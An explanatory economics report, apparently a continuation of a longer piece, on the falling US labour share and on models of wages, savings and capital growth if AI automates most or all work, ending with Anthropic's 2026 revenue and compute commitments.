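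Few studies find an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. In the review that Trammell and Patel cite, Michael Knoblach, Martin Roessler and Patrick Zwerschke (2020) examined 2,419 estimates. After allowing for differences between the studies, they put the long-run elasticity for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022). The average was 0.9, but they argued that journals are more likely to publish high estimates and that a better figure was about 0.3. They also found that comparisons between countries tend to give higher estimates, which is a reason to doubt Karabarbounis and Neiman's 1.25.

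Piketty was right that the capital share had risen, but probably wrong about why. Even with a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, the capital share can rise if machines take over new tasks, dominant firms raise their prices or land becomes scarcer. AI may also replace people more easily than past machines did.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

Most of the fall happened before AI could do much paid work. On Phillips's chart, the labour share had dropped to between 54 and 57% by about 2010, well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it mostly stayed in that range until about 2025.

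AI could have played a larger part in the latest drop, which Barr describes as particularly steep. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the labour share fell 1.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is a little under one percentage point. Even if AI caused all of that drop, it would account for only about a fifteenth of the fall since 1960.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused even that much. Scheid attributes the recent decline at least partly to firms adopting AI. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) blames automation more generally, noting that productivity kept rising while employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024. But output per worker would also rise if firms had hired too many people after the pandemic and then stopped hiring.

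Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate AI, and came from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and tighter cost control. He does think AI has made large firms more dominant, and he doesn't think the labour share will necessarily stop falling at 50%.

Total hours worked rose 0.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while output rose 2.5%. This supports Daco, because hours should be falling if AI were replacing large numbers of people. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, but also signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors. Total hours could easily rise despite losses of that kind.

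Prices also contributed to the fall. The labour share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the year to the second quarter, labour cost per unit rose 1.4%, and the share fell because businesses raised their prices by more. A firm can raise prices faster than its labour costs because AI has given it an advantage over its rivals, or just because customers have come to expect inflation.

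Productivity growth then rose to an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, and labour cost per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). This is what one would expect if AI were starting to do a lot of work, but quarterly productivity figures vary too much to show whether it is.

AI might also hurt workers before it can do their jobs. In October 2026 the economist Paul Krugman argued that investment in data centres crowds out investment that would create more jobs. Data centres compete with housing for loans, electricians and building materials. If heavy borrowing for data centres keeps interest rates high, some houses won't get built, and the people who would have built them will have to look for other work.

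Some of Roytburg's evidence fits this. In September 2026, high interest rates were hurting housing and hiring was weak, while data centres kept construction and manufacturing busy. Much of the equipment in those data centres is imported. Annual net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, had reached $450 billion, up from about $50 billion through 2023. Money spent on an imported server mostly goes abroad, unlike money spent on a house, which mostly pays people in America.

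Interest rates were also high for other reasons, including inflation, and building data centres employs a lot of people. Crowding out would also have to be very large to move the labour share much. If workers receive 53% of national income, and the country loses housebuilding worth 1% of national income, of which workers would have received 70%, the labour share falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. Krugman's argument may therefore explain weak hiring better than the record-low labour share.

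Crowding out would probably also be temporary, because lenders and electricians can go back to housing when firms stop building so many data centres. But firms that have learned to do a task with AI have little reason to return to paying people for it, unless people become cheaper than the AI.

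## Wages in models where AI can do every job

Economists who assume that AI will take over all or nearly all tasks disagree about what people would earn. Wages grow forever in some of their models, while in others they rise and then collapse, or end up too low to pay for food. Most of these models use the task-based approach described in the last section, and they differ mainly in what would be scarce once human work was no longer scarce. Many use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can do all the work people do.

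### Why the last human tasks pay so well

Farms produce far more than they did a century ago, but farming is a smaller share of the economy because food is cheap and there is a limit to how much people eat. Spending has moved to things that are hard to produce more efficiently, such as nursing. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called cost disease, in 1967.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea to AI. In their model tasks are gross complements, just as a hospital can't make up for missing nurses with extra blood tests. As machines make a task cheaper, its share of spending shrinks, and the money goes to the tasks that still need people. In the simple model in the last section, each task's share stayed the same however cheap the task became.

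If machines do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest, output is

Y = [β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is capital, L is labour and ρ is again 1 − 1/σ, with σ now the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, people do 10% of the tasks, and capital is plentiful enough that workers receive two thirds of income. Machines then take over most of the tasks people still do, leaving them with 1% of the total. The effect on pay depends on how much capital grows in the meantime.

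| Tasks people do | Capital per worker | Labour share | Wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | starting level | 67% | 100 |
| 1% | unchanged | 2% | 6 |
| 1% | 10 times as much | 14% | 450 |
| 1% | 121 times as much | 67% | 10,000 |

In the bottom row, workers do only a hundredth of the tasks but receive two thirds of a far larger total income, because machines have made everything else so cheap that most spending goes on the work people still do. In the second row, firms have automated just as many tasks but have no extra machines, and wages fall by 94%.

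Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The capital share starts at zero and levels off at about one third, even though people end up with almost no tasks. It levels off only if automation is slow enough for investment to keep up, and otherwise it can go to 100%. The result also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, which they call a shortcoming.

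In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure this race in the United States. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, but the capital share rose only from 35% to 42%. They attribute the small rise to machines improving at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. This made the automated tasks cheap and held down the income from them.

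Jones and Tonetti got their figures for automated tasks by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast, their minimum for the gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They also calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, output rises by a factor of

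(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what workers are paid for and a third of the economy. Output rises by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, but more than triples at 0.75, so the result depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows precisely. The calculation assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. If they could move into the remaining jobs, output would rise further, but they would compete with the people already there.

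Capital's long-run share of income depends on the last tasks left to people. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, the capital share eventually falls towards zero, because machine output becomes almost free and nearly all income goes to the people doing that 3%. If machines can do every task, the capital share rises to 100%. If people always have some tasks left but their share of tasks keeps shrinking, the capital share stays near 37%.

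In a simulation based on the historical pace of automation across American business, economic growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. Growth figures could therefore look reassuring for decades even as workers' share of income fell toward zero. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the cases diverge much sooner, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

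Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to "weak links", the tasks that hold everything else back. AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or years, while economists who take weak links seriously expect small ones. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the large gains arrive only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. A long delay would benefit workers, because their pay is highest while they are the weak link.

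### The threshold where labour stops being scarce

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) uses the same production formula but asks what happens if people run out of tasks. Korinek and Suh break work into small mental operations, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's face, and rank them by how much computing each would take. As computers improve, machines can do increasingly demanding operations. If human tasks have no upper limit on difficulty, some always remain for people. But the brain's computing power is finite, so there may well be a limit, and machines would eventually pass it.

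In the last section, new tasks helped to restore the labour share. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job only recombines old operations. Writing prompts for AI is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, describing it, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that could do all the old operations could therefore do the new job as soon as the job appeared.

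In this model, wages first rise with automation and then fall. At first, automation lets firms use their plentiful capital on more tasks, while workers concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Later, workers crowd into so few tasks that one more worker adds little output.

Suppose an economy has ten units of capital for every worker, and a unit of capital does as much as a worker at any automated task. Labour stays scarce until machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or 91%. By then firms have spread their capital over so many tasks that each automated task has only as many units of capital as each human task has workers. An extra worker then adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital, so both earn the same.

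Wages can fall abruptly, and their earlier growth can give workers little warning. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, total wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of the tasks, then drop by about 85% before that share reaches 91%.

More capital can make labour scarce again, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. With the numbers Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages eventually grow 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Wage growth peaks at 18% a year when machines take over 9% of those tasks each year. It falls to 6% when they take over 15%, and wages collapse when they take over more than 18%.

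These limits are high because Korinek and Suh assume that a dollar's worth of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year once it can do everything. With less productive machines, savings would grow more slowly, and slower automation would be enough to bring wages down.

If machines can do every task, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within 5. In the five-year case, wages collapse after about 3 years. The economy then grows 18% a year, but wages stay at their new level, which the simulation's starting values imply is a little over a third of the initial wage.

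In another simulation, AI quickly automates much of the work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make workers scarce again. Slower automation could also protect wages, but the lost output would grow over time. Reserving jobs such as priest and judge for people could protect wages too.

Wages do worse if production also needs an input whose supply is fixed, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh add such an input and give it 10% of income. Even if machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks always remain, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The fixed supply limits how much capital is worth building, so automation eventually outpaces the growth of capital.

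### Restrepo's cap on wages

After the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, a worker earns the same as a machine. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) calculates this wage when the machine is a computer. The paper defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite, though possibly very large, amount of compute. For physical work, compute includes the energy and equipment that a computer would need. The model assumes that total compute grows without limit.

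The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth. Unless people or machines keep doing more of it, either output stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and national defence. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, and without the price of that work soaring. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

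AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did one kind, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would keep rising. At some point using compute would be cheaper, however much the job required. Supplementary work may stay with people permanently, because its price does not have to rise that far.

Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, compute and people add to output separately. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

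Y = P × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's total compute, H is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and P is the output from one more unit of compute. In the formulas earlier in this report, more machines usually made each worker more productive. Here they don't. If Q is 100, H is 10 and P is 1, output is 110 and workers receive 10 of it, or 9%. If compute doubles, output rises to 210 and workers still receive 10, which is now less than 5%.

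Each worker earns the value of the compute they save. If renting the compute to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs $30, the bookkeeper earns $30 an hour. A worker with several skills earns the most in the job that would take the most compute, even if that job is easy for a person.

The cost of doing a job with compute also caps pay for supplementary work. Suppose a furniture restorer earns $20 an hour, and the compute to do an hour of the same work would cost $50. Nobody would automate the job at that wage, but if the restorer's pay rose above $50, customers would switch to the machine. Restrepo argues that a job can be safe from automation because it pays too little to be worth automating.

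This cap stays above zero even as AI gets cheaper. Better programs lower it because they need less compute for the same job, but Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually stop. After that, only the number of computers grows. Doubling the compute then doubles output, so each unit of compute keeps its value, and so does the worker who replaces it.

Restrepo concludes that wages become decoupled from economic growth and that the labour share goes to zero. He also thinks that, besides income, people would lose the knowledge that others depend on them. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his model it would barely be affected.

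### How much compute it would take

The labour share in Restrepo's model can be no higher than

H/(Q + H)

The size of H is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people give an H of 8 × 10^25 operations a second. Restrepo puts the world's total compute at 10^21, so the limit on the labour share is now 99.999%, which is effectively no limit. For that limit to fall to 1%, Q would have to be 99 times H, or about 7.9 × 10^27, which is about eight million times the current total.

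Restrepo's figure for total compute is out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI compute is equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. The estimate dates from January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the total is about 1.5 × 10^22 operations a second.

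| Total compute today (operations a second) | Growth needed if a person equals 10^16 | Growth needed if a person equals 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 (Restrepo) | 8 million times | 800 million times |
| 1.5 × 10^22 (Epoch AI) | 530,000 times | 53 million times |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of 530,000 in about 12 years, but it can hardly keep tripling every year for that long without much better chips. The Decoder reports that the 15 million chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. At the same efficiency, 530,000 times as much compute would need about a million times as much power as the city uses.

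The brain figures may also be a poor guide to wages. The wage depends on how much compute a program needs to do the job, which could be much more or much less than a brain uses. Bookkeeping software already does some parts of a bookkeeper's job with a tiny fraction of the compute in a human brain.

### Whether workers gain overall

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher with AGI than without it. Suppose 1% of workers, with the usual mix of skills, moved to a place without AI and worked as people did before AGI. They would produce what they used to earn. A competitive economy already puts people where they add the most, so they must add at least that much where they are now.

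This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is exactly what it would be if machines had never done any tasks. Workers could therefore lose all their gains from two centuries of automation, and Restrepo's guarantee would still hold.

The guarantee applies only to workers as a group. Individual pay depends on what limits automation. If compute is the constraint, firms automate each task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Pay in a trade then dips while AI takes over one of its tasks, and workers gradually move to others. Under some further assumptions, total wages rise throughout.

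If the constraint is knowing how to write the programs, wages change suddenly. Firms already have plenty of compute, so they use a new program as soon as it works. The last people who could do a bottleneck task may have been earning very high pay, as in Aghion and colleagues' model. When AI learns that task, their pay drops at once to the cost of the compute needed to do it.

In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite research by Autor and Thompson showing that wages fell when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also worry that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to pay workers less than they add to output, whereas Restrepo's wage results assume that workers are paid what they add.

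Thompson and colleagues object to the assumption that output always doubles when compute and labour double. A shortage of rare minerals might prevent it. People also change what they want as they get richer, and some things, such as athletic contests, lose their point if a machine does them. They concede that growth could continue despite this last objection, as long as AI can do enough of the other work.

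Thompson and colleagues' most practical objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. The performance of ordinary processors grew 52% a year around the turn of the century but only 4% a year by 2015–2018. AI chips have improved for longer, but they expect these chips to reach the same physical limits. Growth in compute would then depend on spending more, and automating a task might be possible for decades before it was worth the money.

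A study of jobs that computer vision could already do found that people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The price of AI that Roodman and Bye measured has recently fallen much faster, by about 92% a year. But much of that fall comes from better programs, which lower the cap on wages in Restrepo's model. Better programs that made up for a shortage of chips would therefore bring automation sooner and leave workers with less pay when it came.

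### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Workers in Restrepo's model need only a skill, but real workers also need buildings, vehicles, power lines and land. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, argues that the number of AI workers could grow much faster than the supply of these inputs. The world's compute doubles every few years or faster, while doubling the US rail network would take a huge effort.

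Barnett uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, the case in which the elasticity between capital and labour is exactly one:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

The wage equals the output that one more worker adds, aA × L^(a−1) × K^b. L counts both people and AI workers, because they do the same jobs, and K is factories, roads and other traditional capital.

Suppose labor's exponent a is two thirds, capital's exponent b is one third, and AI multiplies the effective workforce by a thousand while capital K stays the same. The wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−1/3), or one tenth, so somebody who earned $40 an hour now earns $4. Output is a hundred times larger, but people's wages make up less than 0.1% of it, and the rest goes to the owners of AI and other capital.

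If factories and other capital also grow a thousandfold, the wage returns to $40. If they grow only eightfold, it would be $8. Better technology could also raise the wage, but it would have to make everything ten times as productive to offset the whole fall.

The 90% figure depends heavily on the elasticity. With the same starting shares of income, the thousandfold rise in workers would cut the wage by only 32% if the elasticity were 2, but by more than 99.99% if it were 0.5, because each worker would have almost nothing to work with. Most of the evidence in the last section points to an elasticity below one, so Barnett's formula probably understates how much a shortage of factories would lower pay.

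It is harder to say how long such a shortage would last. In the Cobb-Douglas example, each factory earns a hundred times as much as before. That is an enormous incentive to build more, and AI workers could help build them. Barnett accepts this, and thinks AI might also speed up technological progress enough to keep wages stable or rising for many years.

Barnett's long-run argument depends on land and energy. Suppose land receives 10% of income, labour 60% and capital 30%. If workers and capital both grow a thousandfold and land doesn't grow, the wage halves. New technology can offset this only for a while. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which Barnett considers physically impossible.

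Before the Industrial Revolution, wages in crowded countries also fell when land ran short, but they stopped at subsistence because hungry people died or had fewer children. AI workers would remove this floor. Their number would keep growing as long as they earned enough to cover their energy and hardware, which could cost less than feeding a person. They would also bid for the land that grows the food. A person could then be able to work but earn too little to live on, like the horses of the 1930s whose work was worth less than their upkeep.

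Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These odds are personal judgements that allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people. Barnett also stresses that people might still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

Land is also the weak point in Restrepo's guarantee, because workers who moved away from AI would have to outbid AI companies for farmland. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that AI could make more land and energy usable. Total income from everything except compute, including rent from land, would rise in any case, but that would be little help to a worker who owns no land.

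### Which assumption decides the wage

| Model | What is scarce in the end | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Tasks that only people do | Keeps rising | About two thirds |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Machines | Rises, then collapses to what a machine earns | Goes to zero |
| Restrepo | Compute | Stops rising at the cost of replacing the worker | Goes to zero |
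| Barnett, long run | Land and energy | Falls, possibly below subsistence | Goes to zero |

If AI can do every job and keeps multiplying, the labour share falls to almost nothing, but the hourly wage depends on other assumptions. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage stays flat after the collapse because they hold general technology fixed. It stays flat in Restrepo's main model for the same reason.

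Both papers also consider AI that does research. In Restrepo's version, new ideas make both compute and people more productive. If compute grows 20% a year and ideas get harder to find at a rate that holds technical progress to 10%, output grows 30% a year. The formula implies that wages grow 10% a year, doubling about every seven years, while the labour share still goes to zero. Korinek and Suh also find that automated research raises wages, though they don't say for how long. On Barnett's argument, wage growth would end when technology approached its physical limits.

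Models built on past evidence tend to predict better outcomes for wages. In Wabenga Yango (2026), *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, better AI raises wages unless it replaces people much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come from machines that could do only some of the work, so they are weak evidence about machines that could do all of it.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

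The principle of comparative advantage implies that people would always have something useful to do, because compute is limited and using it for one job means not using it for another. In theory, the same principle left work for horses after tractors arrived, but in practice tractors largely replaced them.

Suppose a day of compute costs $100 and can write 100 contracts or mark 50 essays. A person can write one contract or mark two essays in a day. The AI gives up two contracts for each essay it marks, while the person gives up only half a contract, so the person should mark essays. But the AI could mark two essays for $4, so nobody will pay the person more than $4 a day.

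The principle allows that figure to fall. If the same compute rents for $50 next year, the person's day is worth $2. Barnett points out more generally that comparative advantage shows only that both sides gain from trade, and that the person's gain may be too small to live on.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that any jobs will be done only by people. In the textbook example, Portugal specialises in wine and England in cloth, but Restrepo points out that the theory requires only one of the two countries to specialise. When one country is far larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price of each. AI, which Amodei describes as "a country of geniuses in a data center", would be the larger country, so it would do most of the work even in jobs where people have a comparative advantage, such as marking essays.

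The principle does imply that people do at least as well by trading with AI as they would on their own. That would set a reliable minimum for living standards if people could still live on their own. A village with its own fields, tools and fuel could refuse any wage that left it worse off than farming, but someone who rents a flat and owns no land doesn't have that option.

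## When AI income can pay for more AI

In the models of the last section, wages depend on how fast machines multiply. Someone has to pay for those machines with income they don't spend on things like food or holidays. Some of this saving now comes from wages, for example through pension contributions. If AI takes over people's jobs, that saving may shrink just as firms want to build more machines.

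The owner of an AI system can use the income it earns from paid work to buy more compute and train a better model, which then earns more. This loop can run without workers' savings only if owners reinvest enough to replace equipment as it loses value and to pay for further automation.

### Machines that cut their own funding

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, describe an economy in which better machines eventually lead to fewer machines. People live for two periods. The young have no skills, earn a wage, spend half of it and save the rest. Their savings buy machines and training, which bring them an income in old age, and the old spend everything they have. Output is

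Y = 10 × (L + uM)^0.6 × S^0.4

where L is young workers, M is machines, S is skills and u is the number of young workers one machine can replace. (The paper's text gives exponents of 0.5, but its results fit 0.6 and 0.4.) At first a machine does the work of one young person. Then, without warning, machines improve and each does the work of ten.

| | Before | When machines improve | One generation later | Long run |
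|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Output almost triples at first, but the wage halves. The young therefore save half as much, and the next generation has fewer machines and less training. In the long run, output is 25% higher than at the start, but the economy has half as many machines.

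Sachs and Kotlikoff conclude that only people who own the machines when they improve end up better off. This conclusion depends on how the model weighs consumption in youth against consumption in old age. In the long run, people consume 60% less when young and 59% more when old, and their total consumption is higher than before. They count as worse off because, in the model, halving consumption in youth cancels out doubling it in old age.

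The wage falls because machines are perfect substitutes for young workers. Better machines would raise the wage if the elasticity of substitution between the two were below 2.5 and the other numbers stayed the same.

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) found a similar pattern with software. In its model, code at first lasts for only one period. Then 70% of it starts to survive into the next, and programmers have to compete with older code. If people save 20% of their income, national income rises 13%, then falls to 28% below where it began. Wages end up 44% lower. The stock of capital ends up 65% lower, partly because people earn less and partly because they put their savings into rights to old code instead of new equipment. National income ends up 10% lower if people save 50% of their income, and 20% higher if they save 95%.

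In the 2015 model, everybody has a job and firms sell everything they produce, but people can't afford enough new capital to keep production up. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, instead presents this as a shortage of customers for what robots make.

The results of both models depend on what happens to the income from the machines. The old own the machines and spend all the income from them, so nobody reinvests it. Under Sachs and Kotlikoff's remedy, when machines improve, the government takes about a fifth of them from the old, uses part of the income from that share to replace machines as they wear out, and gives the rest to the young. Every generation is then better off.

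Kotlikoff defends the assumption that the old spend everything, and says there is hardly any evidence that people in rich countries look after the next generation. But *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites research showing that people who live mainly on capital income save a larger share of their income than wage earners do. If so, automation would shift income towards people who save more. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) argues that such a shift could sustain an economy with much more capital.

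### Automation breakaway

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call AI that does people's work "artificial labour". It acts like labour in production because it does tasks that would otherwise need a person. But an investor can buy it, own it and make more of it, so it accumulates like capital. They define automation breakaway as the point at which owners save enough out of capital and AI income to pay for further automation without workers' savings.

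An economy has reached breakaway when B is zero or more, where

B = (saving out of capital income) + (saving out of AI income) − (cost of upkeep and further automation)

Suppose an economy earns $100, of which workers receive $50, owners of ordinary capital $30 and owners of AI $20. The two groups of owners save 40% of their combined $50, or $20. If upkeep costs $16 and the next step in automation costs $3, they have $1 left over. The economy has reached breakaway, even though people may still do most of the tasks. If upkeep cost $18, the owners would be $1 short, and automation could continue only with workers' savings.

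Edhan and Hellman's most surprising result is that breakaway can become more secure while automation lowers output. Leaving out a term for AI that makes workers more productive, their production formula is

Y = K^α × [(1 − β)L^ρ + βΛ^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

where K is ordinary capital, L is human labour, Λ is artificial labour and β is the fraction of tasks that AI does. Ordinary capital receives a share α of income, and ρ is again 1 − 1/σ, with σ now the elasticity of substitution between people and AI. Giving AI another task lowers output if the economy has less artificial labour than human labour.

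In the table, the elasticity is 2, α is 0.3 and there is 13% less artificial labour than human labour. AI's share of tasks rises from 30% to 40%.

| | AI does 30% of tasks | AI does 40% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 | $99.0 |
| Workers' income | $50 | $42.7 |
| Owners' income | $50 | $56.3 |
| Owners' saving | $20 | $22.5 |
| Upkeep and next step | $19 | $19.5 |
| Surplus | $1 | $3.0 |

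Output falls by 1%, but so much income moves from workers to owners that the surplus triples. It is less clear why firms would automate in this case. Edhan and Hellman take the pace of automation as given, but a firm in a competitive market would usually leave a task to people if giving it to AI lowered output. It might automate anyway if the government subsidised AI, or if AI's owners were powerful enough to act together.

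An economy can also lose breakaway after reaching it. For breakaway to last, the surplus must not be falling when it is zero. If the stock of machines stays constant, each new step in automation must therefore raise the owners' saving by at least as much as it raises their costs.

In the simplest version of the model, the cost of automating at a steady pace is proportional to 1/(1 − β), where β is the share of tasks AI does, so it rises steeply when few human tasks remain. In the example, the next step costs $3 when AI does 30% of tasks, $10.50 at 80% and $21 at 90%. The owners could not pay for the $21 step from their own saving. Breakaway would last only if automation slowed, which can happen in the model, or if owners had more or better AI.

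Workers' pay can rise or fall as an economy approaches breakaway. Adding artificial labour without changing which tasks it does always increases the owners' saving. It raises workers' income if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is below 1/α (3.3 in the example) and lowers it if the elasticity is higher.

The jobs that survive could pay well even if total pay collapsed. Suppose a job disappears only when AI can do all ten of its main tasks. About 65% of jobs would still need a person when AI did 90% of tasks, but fewer than 10% would when it did 99%. Close to full automation, the number of jobs falls in proportion to the number of tasks left to people, so average pay in the remaining jobs doesn't have to fall.

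Edhan and Hellman find that if investors expect wages to shrink, and outside money costs more to use than their own, they may begin to cut back on using workers' savings while those savings are still worth having.

### How fast capital could reproduce itself

Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme case in which machines can build more machines without people, and an extra machine always earns as much as the last. The stock of machines then grows each year by

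(saving rate × return) − depreciation

where the return is what machines earn before depreciation. Suppose $100 worth of robots earns $40 a year and loses $30 of its value. If the owners save half their income, they put back $20, which leaves them with $90 worth of robots. The stock shrinks by 10% a year. If they save three quarters, they put back the $30 they lost. If they save 90%, they put back $36, and the stock grows by 6% a year and doubles in about 12 years.

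| Share of income saved | Growth with 30% depreciation | Growth with 10% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10% | +10% |
| 75% | 0% | +20% |
| 90% | +6% | +26% |

If machines also get better at making machines, growth speeds up. Trammell and Korinek show that, on standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, the owners would not cut their saving fast enough as they grew richer to prevent this acceleration, because the return on saving keeps rising. Saving could fall fast enough only if people lost interest in extra consumption quickly enough as they got richer.

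In some models, growth speeds up without limit. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where automation depends on accumulated data, this happens if machines can produce without people and the saving rate stays above some minimum. Machines then take over every task within a finite time, and output becomes infinite. No real economy could produce infinite output, because it would run out of land or energy first.

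Trammell and Korinek add land to their model and give it 5% of income. Output then grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, so 1% technical progress a year produces 20% growth. In an economy where capital receives a third of income and cannot replace people, the same progress produces only 1.5% growth. Without technical progress, the fixed supply of land would eventually stop growth in their model.

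The labour share could stay above zero even if machines reproduced themselves freely, because people might still be needed to make consumer goods. If the elasticity of substitution in consumer-goods production were exactly one, workers would keep a constant share of the income from those goods, although Trammell and Korinek regard this as a special case.

### Albrecht's objection about obsolete machines

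Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to rise to 100% once people are no longer a bottleneck. Albrecht replies that, for this to happen, the return on machines would have to stay high forever, no matter how many were built. Savers want perhaps 3% a year, after depreciation, for putting off spending. A machine might lose 5% of its value each year to physical wear, and could lose another 20 to 30% as newer models come out. If total depreciation is 30%, a machine has to earn 33% a year to be worth buying. Once an extra machine would earn less than that, owners stop adding to the stock, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80%.

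The two-input economy from the beginning of this report illustrates this. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates but never drops below a floor. The capital share equals that floor divided by the current return. If the floor is 25% and investors need a return of 33%, accumulation stops when the capital share reaches 76%. If depreciation were only 10%, investors would need just 13%, which is below the floor, so capital would keep accumulating and its share would keep rising towards 100%.

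However, an obsolete machine can still work. Suppose only 5% of the robots wear out each year, and the rest of the $30 loss comes from new robots getting 26% cheaper. Owners who save half their income end the year with $90 worth of robots instead of $100, but at the new prices this is 22% more robots than they had before.

If the value of each robot's work stays the same, the owners' income rises by 22%, even though their robots are worth less. If the value of that work falls as fast as the robot's price, the owners' income falls by 10%, as Albrecht's argument implies.

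### What AI companies earn and spend

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). This was more than twelve times its revenue a year earlier. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of it came from customers paying for tokens, the small units of data that AI models process. So customers mostly pay for AI according to how much they use it.

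But Anthropic's revenue did not cover its operating costs in the third quarter, when it spent about $5 billion on short-term compute. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements.

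Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue would be $68 billion a year, less than the $70 billion due in that time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other compute payments. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, or investors to keep supplying money.

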